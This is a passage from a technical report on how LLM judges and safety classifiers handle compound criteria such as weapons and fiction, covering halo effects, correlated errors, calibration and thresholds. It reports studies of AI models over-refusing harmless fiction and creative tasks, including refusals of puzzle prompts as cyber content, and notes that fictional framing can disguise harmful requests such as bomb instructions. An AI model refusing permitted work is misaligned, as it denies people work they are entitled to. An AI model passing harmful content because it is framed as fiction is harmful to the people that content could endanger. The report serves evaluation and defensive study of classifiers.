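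This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judges went from judging single criteria to judging the whole rubric. ELLIPSE is a set of essays by English learners.

| Judge | All nine panels | Without ELLIPSE | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | +5.9 (ELLIPSE) | −5.3 (answers to everyday questions) |
| Gemini | +1.4 | −0.7 | +6.1 (ELLIPSE) | −4.5 (assistant replies) |
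| DeepSeek | +0.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 (whole dialogues) | −1.5 (ELLIPSE) |

Of the 27 changes for individual judges and panels, 13 were gains, 11 were losses and three were zero. Only the two ELLIPSE gains remained statistically significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. On the two panels with yes/no criteria, which most resemble a safety classifier's task, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points.

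Luna's accuracy gains on ELLIPSE came mainly from grading less harshly. With separate requests, it gave the right level for only 14.1 per cent of the essay ratings, because on average it placed essays 1.28 levels too low on a five-level scale. With the whole rubric, it placed them 1.05 levels too low. Its accuracy rose from 13.2 to 30.6 per cent for syntax but fell from 44.6 to 32.6 per cent for cohesion. A halo that pulled the ratings for different traits towards each other could have caused these opposite changes, but so could a general change in strictness.

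Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a halo either. Suppose a judge is right about weapons in 90 of 100 texts and about fiction in 90. It gets both right in 80 texts if the errors fall on different texts, and in 90 if they fall on the same ones. A halo could shift the errors onto the same texts, or change which texts the judge wrongly admits, without changing its accuracy on either criterion.

The two studies differ in too many ways for anyone to explain the gap in their results with confidence. Xiong and colleagues used images, older models and pairs of responses selected for being hard to rank. Rao and Callison-Burch used single texts, and they note that the models may have changed in the eight days between their runs. For an operator, the safest reading is that some judges do much worse when one request covers several criteria and others do hardly any worse, so each judge needs its own test.

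Judging one criterion at a time avoids the risk. It took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The increase in cost was smaller because the judges explain every verdict in both modes, so much of the text they write is the same.

### A second judge often makes the same mistake

An operator who suspects a halo might check the result with a different model, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with graded levels, 84 in all, and compared them with the three LLM judges' answers. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. That baseline is high because it reflects how often each LLM judge gave the same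 wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct label. Giving the judges the whole rubric made almost no difference, with 96.8 per cent repeated errors against 50.7 per cent expected.

Some of these answers may count as errors only because the human label is debatable. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. The result for HealthBench, a panel of medical chatbot replies with yes/no criteria, is harder to explain by such disagreement, because the physicians who supplied the labels were unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases. The LLM judges still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

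Adding more judges has the same limitation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine LLM judges 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With reworded instructions, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.394. By the standard formula for correlated votes, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.394), or about 2.2, independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which lowered the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.9.

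Shared errors link different judges' answers to the same criterion, unlike the halo effect, which links one judge's answers to different criteria. They affect any system that combines criteria. Assigning the weapons criterion to one model and the fiction criterion to another prevents one verdict from directly influencing the other, but both models may still misread the same unusual text. If two models each answer the compound question and both accept a text, their agreement is weak evidence that it meets both criteria.

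### When criteria blend together

LLM judges can also mix up what criteria mean. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hu and colleagues found judges confusing qualities such as fluency and relevance, and using their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the written one. This differs from a halo effect caused by putting several criteria in one request, because a judge that takes "fluent" to partly mean "relevant" will do so even when it sees only one criterion.

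Researchers sometimes add to the confusion by defining a criterion inconsistently or not at all. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers had asked LLM judges to rate fluency on the same benchmark of news summaries. One paper used the benchmark's definition, another used its own, and the third gave none. A prompt that gives only the word "fluency" leaves open what the criterion covers. "Framed as fiction" is just as open, since it might or might not include role-play, satire or a true story with invented names.

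Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work by Feuer and colleagues, who found that judges implicitly give some criteria more weight than others. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *JudgeProfile* by asking 21 LLM judges which response was better overall in each of 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

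Judges that disagreed about the winner mostly agreed about the attributes. Pairs of judges agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they picked different winners, and on 91.9 per cent when they picked the same one. These figures exclude two judges that strongly favoured one position. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which home-workout plan was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight found the first more insightful.

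Agreement on some important attributes was lower than the average. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time. Judges therefore sometimes picked different winners because they disagreed about factual accuracy.

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by fitting a model that takes a weighted sum of the judge's attribute judgments and converts it into a probability. This model predicted about 82 per cent of a judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights stayed much the same when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, but the weights varied between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe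 the judges' choices but don't show how the judges reach them.

A weighted sum is a reasonable way to decide which response is better overall, because a very clear answer can make up for missing detail. When two criteria must both hold, however, a high score on one can wrongly make up for a low score on the other, and the verdict also depends on how the judge weights them. Suppose two judges score a text at 0.95 for weapons and 0.15 for fiction, and both answer the compound question with a weighted average. A judge that weights weapons at 0.7 and fiction at 0.3 gets 0.71 and accepts the text. A judge with the opposite weights gets 0.39 and rejects it. Cao and colleagues didn't test compound questions, so it is unknown whether judges answer them this way.

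Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that writing criteria into a prompt gives limited control over how a judge combines them. When they kept the attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. On four judges, they also compared fitting weights to six attributes with listing the same six in a rubric. Fitting weights worked better for three judges, and the two methods worked almost equally well for the fourth. An operator who needs a strict "and" could also combine the separate judgments outside the model, using a t-norm instead of weights.

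### Clinical trials

Clinical trials are a natural test of conjunctions, because a patient is eligible only if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, compared Jev 1.14.0 with the language model Qwen Flash on 2,048 pairs of a patient record and a condition. The models had to say whether the condition was met, was not met, or couldn't be settled from the record. For some conditions, they could also answer that the condition didn't apply. He and colleagues told the models not to decide whether the patient was eligible, so the study contains no decisions about overall eligibility.

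The results for single conditions still show why such verdicts are difficult. On the TrialGPT data, Jev judged 72.6 per cent of conditions correctly when it received them together, and each pairing of a patient with a trial had about nine conditions. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only about 6 per cent of the time. Eligibility verdicts would be right more often than that, because one correctly identified failure is enough to exclude a patient, even if the model misjudges the other conditions.

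Missing information adds another risk. In data from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, Qwen answered "not met" for 75 per cent of the conditions where the record had too little information to decide. That mistake would turn away a patient who might be eligible if the condition was an inclusion criterion, or let through a patient who might be at risk if it was an exclusion criterion.

He and colleagues also ran both models with one condition per request and with all of a patient's conditions together. Rao and Callison-Burch hadn't tested whether questions in one request to a decision model affect each other, so this comparison helps to fill a gap. These are the shares of answers that changed between the two runs:

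| Data | Average conditions per shared request | Jev | Qwen Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 9.1 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| MIMIC-III | 1.0 | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 15.9 | 1.4% | 8.1% |

The MIMIC-III row is an accidental control, because all but six of its 322 conditions were alone in their request both times. Qwen still changed 28 answers and Jev changed 10, so at least 22 of Qwen's changes and four of Jev's must come from ordinary variation between runs. On MIMIC-IV, with about 16 conditions per request, neither model changed its answers more often than on MIMIC-III. Qwen's changes there suggest a modest benefit, since they corrected 48 errors and introduced 27. Jev's corrections and new errors almost cancelled out on all three datasets. These results fit Feng's finding that most decision models keep their answers when the other questions in a request change.

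Splitting a rubric into criteria doesn't remove every compound question, because one criterion can contain several conditions. In one TrialGPT case, a criterion described a complex syndrome defined partly by particular symptoms lasting a particular length of time. The patient had several of the symptoms, but the record didn't show how long they had lasted or confirm everything else the definition required. Jev answered that the information was insufficient. Qwen answered that the criterion was met, whether it was given the criterion alone or with others. He and colleagues picked this example after seeing the answers, so it can't be used to estimate how common the error is. Sending each criterion separately couldn't have prevented the error, because this criterion itself combined several conditions. The operator would have had to ask about the symptoms and their duration separately.

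## How do safety classifiers treat harmful subjects in fiction?

A safety policy often puts a subject and its framing in the same sentence, like the trial criterion that combined several conditions in one definition. Some policies don't mention fiction, while others treat it as an exemption or as a possible disguise.

### Where fiction appears in a policy

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested safety classifiers in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of them, and published the prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The prompt for NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard lists 23 categories, and the entire entry for weapons is "Guns and Illegal Weapons". The prompt doesn't specify whether a gunfight in a novel belongs in that category, so the answer depends on the classifier's training examples. WildGuard's prompt has no list of subjects.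 The classifier has to judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether the model's response is a refusal and whether that response is harmful, with no separate question about the subject or the framing.

Other classifiers take a policy that the operator writes and sends with each request. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for each of Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and all three policies include an exemption for fiction. Under the Granite Guardian policy, a message meets the criterion if it contains or requests content that a safety filter should block about weapons, crime or other listed subjects. Benign "educational, defensive, fictional, news, policy, or high-level discussion" does not meet it. The ShieldGemma policy permits the same kinds of discussion in almost the same words.

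This exemption itself combines two criteria, because a text must be both fictional and "benign" to qualify. A yes/no answer under this policy therefore combines at least three judgments: whether the subject is on the list, whether the text is fiction, and whether the fiction is benign, which is close to the question the classifier was supposed to answer.

The gpt-oss-safeguard policy is more precise, defining a benign mention as a sensitive topic raised for fiction, news or similar purposes "without seeking to enable harm". But its description of safe messages also lists "fiction" without that condition. The policy as a whole still prohibits a request for working bomb instructions in a short story, because only messages that break no rule count as safe. A model that gave too much weight to the word "fiction" could classify the request as safe.

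Artificial Analysis used these policies unchanged on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, each labeled by its own definition of harm. The comparison therefore can't show whether adding or removing the fiction exemption would change a classifier's verdicts. The company says future benchmarks should test the ability to follow a policy supplied at run time. It also advises operators of creative tools to prefer classifiers that rarely block safe content, even if they miss a few unsafe items.

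### When the frame makes no difference

Some policies give fiction no special status. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models against misuse. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories, and a language model generates training examples from it. In the published constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers any conversation about acquiring, producing or weaponising chemicals under the strictest international controls. The harmless list includes movie reviews, school laboratory work and the chemistry of cooking, but not fiction. The classifier's instructions mention fictional role-play only as a possible disguise for a harmful request.

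The same harmless list includes building a gun, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons. So a text it classifies as harmless may still be unsafe, and may even involve weapons.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies a similar rule to chatbot responses. Its LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labeled 7,376 responses as compliant, refusing, or ambiguous. A response with harmful specifics counted as compliant even if it was presented as fiction, because the framing didn't change its content.

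This rule makes sense if the danger comes from information that a reader could use outside the story. But whether a text is fiction is only a rough guide to whether it contains such information. A description of a spaceship's plasma cannon doesn't help a reader build a weapon, while accurate instructions are still accurate when a character reads them aloud. For this purpose, "concerns weapons" and "gives usable instructions" are better criteria than "concerns weapons" and "is not fiction".

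### Real weapons in a story and weapons that exist only in a story

"Weapons and fiction" can mean real weapons information inside a story, or weapons that exist only in a story. A classifier that switches between these meanings from one question to the next can appear to break the conjunction rule even if each answer is reasonable.

Suppose a museum guide in a novel tells visitors that an archer could shoot a longbow faster than a crossbow, which is true and harmless. A classifier might score the passage 0.90 for "Does this concern weapons?", 0.30 for "Is this fiction?" and 0.85 for "Is this weapons information in a story?" The 0.30 is defensible if "fiction" means "invented", since the claim is true. If the question was "Is this framed as fiction?", the passage should score high because it comes from a novel, so the 0.30 is a mistake and the three scores are a genuine conjunction failure.

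Suppose an encyclopedia entry about a fantasy novel mentions that the heroine carries a staff that shoots frost. A classifier might score "Does this concern weapons?" at 0.10, which is right if the policy means real weapons, and "Is this text fiction?" at 0.05, which is right because an encyclopedia entry isn't a story. It might score "Does this concern fictional weapons?" at 0.95. That is also right, even though it far exceeds both other scores (a double overextension), because "fictional" describes the staff and not the text, so the phrase doesn't mean "weapons and fiction". The 0.95 would be a failure if the compound question had been "Does this text concern weapons, and is it a work of fiction?"

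An earlier study suggests that language models can follow such shifts in meaning when the context is clear. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models questions such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. People tend to say yes if its members are paid actors and no if they are painted dummies. The researchers used 28 phrases, each with one short context that favoured yes and one that favoured no. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people, while smaller models were less reliable.

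Without context, people disagree about many such phrases. They usually accept a fake watch as a watch but never accept a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill. Ross and colleagues tested models on 798 phrases, and even the best models matched the spread of human ratings for at most 75 per cent of them. The models did about as well on phrases that never appeared in a large collection of web text as on common ones, so they probably hadn't just memorised the answers. These models are now old, and the study didn't ask about weapons in stories. But its results make it plausible that a classifier that answers no to "weapon" and yes to "fictional weapon" isn't making an error, because it may not count a fictional weapon as a weapon.

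### How often do models refuse harmless fiction?

Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures it with 340 harmless prompts of 12 types, plus 240 unsafe prompts for comparison. Two of the types involve fiction. One asks for the private data of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. The other gives the model a role, such as a mage who is asked how to assassinate people with dream magic. Both examples are harmless because the number and the magic exist only in the story.

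The researchers sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. This table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that received a full or partial refusal.

| Harmless prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data of fictional characters (25) | 8 + 16 | 4 + 12 | 48 + 4 | 64 + 16 |
| Role-play (35) | 0 + 0 | 8.6 + 0 | 48.6 + 8.6 | 37.1 + 5.7 |
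| Facts about public figures (25) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| All 340 prompts, full and partial combined | 3.9 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 21.1 |

The study gives Qwen2-VL's overall refusal rate as 57.2 per cent in the text but 27.4 per cent in the table. The higher figure is exactly the sum of the model's two role-play percentages, so it is probably a copying error.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models have trouble telling real scenarios from fictional ones. That fits Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-Coder, the two smaller and more specialised models, much better than it fits DeepSeek-R1, which refused none of the 35 role-play prompts, or Llama-3.3, which refused three. Counting partial refusals also overstates the problem, because they include replies in which a model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, which is a sensible answer when no such number exists. If only full refusals count,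 DeepSeek-R1 rejected two of the 25 requests for fictional private data and Llama-3.3 rejected one.

Comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either, because the prompts about public figures ask for things that aren't private, like Lionel Messi's World Cup statistics. A fairer comparison would use Harry Potter's social security number and a real person's. The benchmark contains some unsafe prompts that closely copy safe ones, such as one about strangling a person instead of a tangle of Christmas lights, but the study reports refusals of unsafe prompts only as totals for each model.

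Words that name the harmful subject seem to cause many of the refusals. Yuan and colleagues marked the words in each prompt that they expected to trigger a refusal. They then used a standard method to estimate how much each word contributed to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, and it identified the marked words with 82 per cent accuracy.

Benchmarks sometimes differ on how to label fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, discusses a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*. The test data labelled the request unsafe, but the classifier labelled it safe, which the paper considers arguably correct. The request is harmless under Yuan and colleagues' definitions, so the same verdict would be wrong on one benchmark and right on the other. Among the classifier's genuine mistakes, the main false alarms came from alarming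 words in harmless contexts. The main misses were harmful requests in adversarial prompts, including elaborate fictional ones, so fiction can contribute to both kinds of error.

### Does a longer fictional setting help?

Yuan and colleagues also built 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Some are fictional, such as a civilisation with magical powers, and others are practical, such as a translation exercise. Each prompt is supposed to be safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 did best, complying fully with 70 per cent of the first five prompts in each scenario and 56 per cent of all 20. For Qwen2-VL, the share fell from just under 40 per cent to 27 per cent.

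This decline doesn't prove that the models ignored the setting. According to the study, a model received the scenario only with the first prompt. Each later input contained just the new prompt and up to four of the model's own recent responses. By the twentieth prompt, the input might not have included any statement that the setting was fictional.

The researchers also ran the prompts without any context, and full compliance generally fell. If the context worked as an exemption, removing it should have raised full refusals. Full refusals rose sharply for DeepSeek-Coder, but for the other three models, they stayed about the same or fell slightly over 20 prompts. The results combine fictional and practical scenarios, so they can't show how much a fictional setting helps.

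The labels are also open to dispute. If a model gave real, harmful details inside one of these scenarios, Yuan and colleagues would count the response as the desired full compliance, but under the rule in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* it would count as compliance with a harmful request.

### Evidence from newer systems

All four models in the main refusal test came out between June 2024 and January 2025, and there is less evidence about newer models. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing interactive stories, in which the audience's choices affect the plot. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and repeated attempts gave the same result. Two of the prompts asked for puzzles, one for a system of rules and one for a plot to fit an existing outline. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from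 a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the stories, twice refused to grade another model's puzzle.

These counts are not error rates, and the benchmark wasn't designed to measure over-refusal. But the counts show that leading 2026 systems still sometimes reject harmless creative work. The "cyber" label also shows that a classifier can put a story in the wrong subject category before its framing matters.

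Some of the other failures had nothing to do with safety. When Koenitz and colleagues asked for a story about a character with a childhood fear of bananas, a model replied that it knew of no such game and didn't want to make things up. It had treated a request for fiction as a factual question. In an over-refusal test, a reply like this could look like excessive caution about the subject.

Anthropic has published error rates from real traffic, but not for fiction. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues describe raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The successor system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of Claude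 Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Its second stage reads the prompt and the response together, whereas the original system used a separate classifier for each. This could make the system more or less likely to refuse fiction, because a response alone may not show whether it belongs to a story.

A low average rate of wrongly flagged text can hide a much higher rate for one kind of text. The original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Fiction could also have a higher rate. If one harmless query in a hundred came from a thriller writer asking about poisons, and the newer system refused one in 20 of those, these refusals alone would account for its entire 0.05 per cent refusal rate on harmless queries.

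### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal is a single verdict, so it doesn't reveal whether the model misjudged a criterion or combined the criteria incoherently. Suppose a policy blocks requests for private data about real people, the threshold is 0.5, and a classifier blocks the request for Harry Potter's social security number. These made-up scores would all produce that verdict:

| Requests private data | Concerns a real person | Both | What went wrong |
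|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | The classifier took Harry Potter for a real person |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Single overextension |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Double overextension |

Only the second and third rows break the conjunction rule. The studies in this section measure how often a system rejects fiction that the researchers consider harmless. None of them reports separate answers about a harmful subject, a fictional frame and the combination for the same texts, so they don't measure double overextension for weapons and fiction, and their refusal rates can't be used to estimate it. Most of them also test chatbots, which can refuse for reasons that a separate safety classifier doesn't share.

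### Judges disagree about what is safe

Asking about each criterion separately would expose these differences, but the answers also depend on which model gives them. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges a request and GPT-4o-Mini's response to it. They asked each judge, in a single prompt, whether the response was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings and took account of the user's culture. None of the criteria concerned fiction.

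The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These are the results for the English responses, with the plain percentage agreement in brackets. "Advice" covers regulated fields such as finance, as well as automated decisions about people, and "violence" also covers crime and self-harm.

| Criterion | Advice (300 responses) | Violence (56 responses) |
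|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed 74 per cent of the time on whether advice is safe, which the alpha shows is no better than chance. Judges answering at random, with the same overall share of yes answers, would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time.

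The better result for violence may not hold for fiction. GPT-4o-Mini refused most of the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, so the judges mainly agreed in labeling refusals as safe. A violent short story would be harder to judge, because it contains the violence and the judge has to decide whether the fictional framing makes it acceptable.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from different standards rather than random error. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all, while the other judges rated most of it safe. Haiku's ratings of the same responses in six languages were fairly consistent, with an alpha of 0.58. The judges also rated the requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Llama-3.3-70B rated 81 per cent of the advice requests safe, while Gemma-3-27B rated only 13 per cent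 safe and most of the others dual-use. Judges could disagree in the same way about a request for a thriller plot unless the policy defines what "safe" means for fiction.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for its verdicts on advice. In several cases, the judge described a safety problem under "helpful" or "warnings" but still marked the response as safe. This is the opposite of a halo effect, because evidence that should have changed one verdict affected only another. A judge that assesses safety and fictional framing together could make the same mistake by noting under "fiction" that a story contains working instructions but still marking it as safe.

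## How should a two-criterion classifier be calibrated and tested?

A classifier's scores can be well calibrated for each criterion and still give the wrong probability when combined. Suppose exactly half the texts in a collection concern weapons, exactly half are framed as fiction, and the classifier gives every text 0.5 on each criterion. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the share of texts that meet both criteria can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The product rule gives 0.25 in every case.

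Classifiers with more than two classes have the same problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes class-wise calibration, where each class's probability is right on average when checked alone, from joint calibration, where all the probabilities must be right at the same time. Class-wise calibration doesn't guarantee joint calibration.

Picking one score out of several can also make the result miscalibrated. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) gives a two-label example in which each label's score is calibrated but the score of the top-ranked label is not. The minimum rule has a similar weakness because it also picks a score by comparing it with another. Suppose a collection is half thrillers and half army manuals, and a poor classifier gives every text 0.5 for fiction. That score is calibrated, because half the texts are fiction. For weapons,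 the classifier gives the thrillers 0.6 and the manuals 0.4, which are the true frequencies. The minimum rule then returns 0.5 for the thrillers, although 60 per cent of them meet both criteria, and 0.4 for the manuals, although none of them do.

In this example, a calibrated joint score for the thrillers would be 0.6, higher than their fiction score of 0.5. Calibrating the scores for all three questions can therefore produce a conjunction failure.

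### Fitting the joint score to joint labels

To calibrate a joint score, an operator needs texts that people have labelled by whether they meet both criteria. The simplest method is to group texts with similar component scores and count how many in each group meet both. Suppose 400 texts have both component scores close to 0.5, and annotators decide that 140 of them meet both criteria. The calibrated joint score for such texts is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.02. With only 40 texts, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the operator couldn't confidently distinguish 0.35 from the 0.25 that the product rule gives.

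Scores vary too much for this to work everywhere, so operators usually fit a curve. In logistic regression, a standard method, they convert each score to log-odds and find the weights that best predict the human labels. The input can be the compound question's score alone or that score plus the two component scores. The compound score may carry information about how the criteria are connected in a given text, and the component scores can correct it when it is too high or too low. More inputs require more labelled texts, and operators have to check the result on texts not used in the fitting.

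*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) discusses the harder case of texts with many possible labels. Multiplying the probabilities for every label that applies and every label that doesn't gives numbers so small that they are hard to interpret or check. Researchers have also tried copulas, functions that describe how separate probabilities depend on each other, but estimating them for many rare labels is still an open problem. Two criteria are much easier, because the overlap among texts with a given pair of component scores is a single number, the share that meet both criteria.

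Fitted scores are accurate only for a mix of texts like the one used for fitting. If a quarter of the labelled texts meet both criteria but only one in a hundred real messages does, the scores will be far too high in use. The operator can avoid this by fitting on a random sample of real messages or by weighting each labelled text by how common its type is among real messages.

Fitting a separate curve to each question can also break the conjunction rule for individual texts. Suppose a text scores 0.55 for weapons and 0.45 for the conjunction, and fitting changes these to 0.45 and 0.50. The conjunction now scores higher than weapons alone, which violates the upper bound. A test for overextension therefore needs to cover the fitted scores that the system will use, as well as the raw ones.

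### Where should the threshold go?

Evidence from decision models suggests that 0.5 is often a poor threshold. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 public datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They measured calibration by grouping its answers by stated probability and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups. When Jev chose between options, the gap was about three percentage points.

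Jev's yes/no answers were less reliable. On eight datasets with one yes/no question per text, it underestimated the probability of yes, giving an average of 46.5 per cent, while the right answer was yes 51.8 per cent of the time. On datasets that asked about many labels, most of them rare, it overestimated the probability, giving an average of 20.9 per cent, while the right answer was yes only 4.1 per cent of the time.

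Putting many questions in one request probably didn't cause the high scores. Li and colleagues found that sending Jev ten questions together changed its answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as sending one question twice did. The rarity of the labels is a more likely cause. As Deußer and colleagues point out, Jev answers each question separately, without the information that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text. Compound questions may have the same problem, because a conjunction is never more common than its rarer criterion. A joint score could then be too high even if the component scores are about right. This is a guess, since the study reports no results for compound questions.

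Deußer and colleagues also chose the threshold using 1,000 labelled examples and applied it unchanged to the test data. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admitted items that should have been admitted) with recall. Two of the tasks come from ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules.

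| Task | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in ToxicChat | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Toxic messages in ToxicChat | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| Void clauses in German consumer contracts | 0.204 | 0.204 |

The jailbreak threshold rose to 0.85. An operator who wanted to find messages that are both toxic and jailbreaks would therefore need quite different thresholds for the two criteria, and a third for the compound question. Tuning can also reduce performance on test data. For Qwen3.8-27B, the tuned jailbreak threshold lowered F1 from 0.743 to 0.726.

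No threshold can fix Jev's errors on the German contracts. Given one void clause and one valid one, Jev scored the void clause higher only about 78 per cent of the time. For attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, the equivalent figure was about 98 per cent, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of them. A lower threshold would help there because the scores already separate these attempts from other text.

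A threshold is also specific to the exact question it was tuned on. According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe advises against reusing a threshold tuned on one question format in another. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding options changed the relative probabilities Jev gave the original options, even when the new ones received almost no probability. A log-odds shift of 0.3, typical of the larger effects, turns a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76. An operator who adds "unclear" as an option alongside the four combinations of weapons and fiction would need to check the threshold again.

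A low average calibration error doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for ambiguous texts. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error of about five percentage points for Jev on 10,938 questions, lower than for any of the text-generating models they tested. They also wrote 100 four-option questions containing numbers that determined each option's exact probability. Jev picked the most probable option every time, but gave it an average probability of 89.35 per cent when the correct figure was 35.60 per cent.

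The difference probably arises because the text or general knowledge settles most benchmark questions, so high probabilities are usually justified. But if Jev scores borderline texts the way it scores the 100 constructed questions, it could return 0.9 for a text on which informed people are evenly split, and that score would pass almost any threshold. Operators should therefore check calibration separately on texts on which their annotators disagree.

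### When several answers are correct

A text can be both about weapons and fictional. If an operator offers "weapons" and "fiction" as options of one Choice question, the options' probabilities must sum to 1, so these two can't both exceed 0.5, however clearly the text meets both criteria.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested how the decision models Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions divide the total. In one question, the models were asked which of two tennis players was older and told to choose, from ten passages, every one that supports the answer. One passage gave Chanda Rubin's date of birth and another gave Maria Sharapova's, so a reader needs both. Jev gave 0.93 to Rubin's passage and 0.07 to Sharapova's. The other two models gave Rubin's passage at least 0.93.

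Sharapova's passage might seem less relevant, so Munot also offered five identical copies of one correct option, which should receive 0.20 each. The highest and lowest copies differed by an average of 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 for the other two models, which usually favoured whichever copy came first.

These uneven shares make thresholds hard to use. Munot looked for the threshold that most often selected all the correct options and no wrong ones. The best values were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in an example from TypeSafe's documentation. Munot chose these thresholds and tested them on the same data, and the models still selected exactly the right set in only 34 to 64 per cent of cases.

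Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the fixed total, but it did worse in eight of nine comparisons, getting 24 to 54 per cent of sets exactly right. The calibration error for these questions was only three to nine percentage points, but it rose to 8 to 18 points without the answers that had a probability below 0.1. Those made up 46 to 78 per cent of all answers, and nearly all of them concerned obviously wrong options. A safety classifier that mostly receives harmless messages could look well calibrated for the same reason.

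### How errors combine under "and"

Suppose an operator asks about weapons and fiction separately and admits a text only if both answers are yes. Each question has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means it says yes to 90 per cent of texts that meet the criterion, and a specificity of 90 per cent, which means it says no to 90 per cent of those that don't. If the errors are independent, the operator can multiply:

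- A text that meets both criteria needs two correct answers, so the system admits 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.
- A text that meets one criterion needs one correct answer and one wrong one, so the system admits 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent.
- A text that meets neither needs two wrong answers, so the system admits 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

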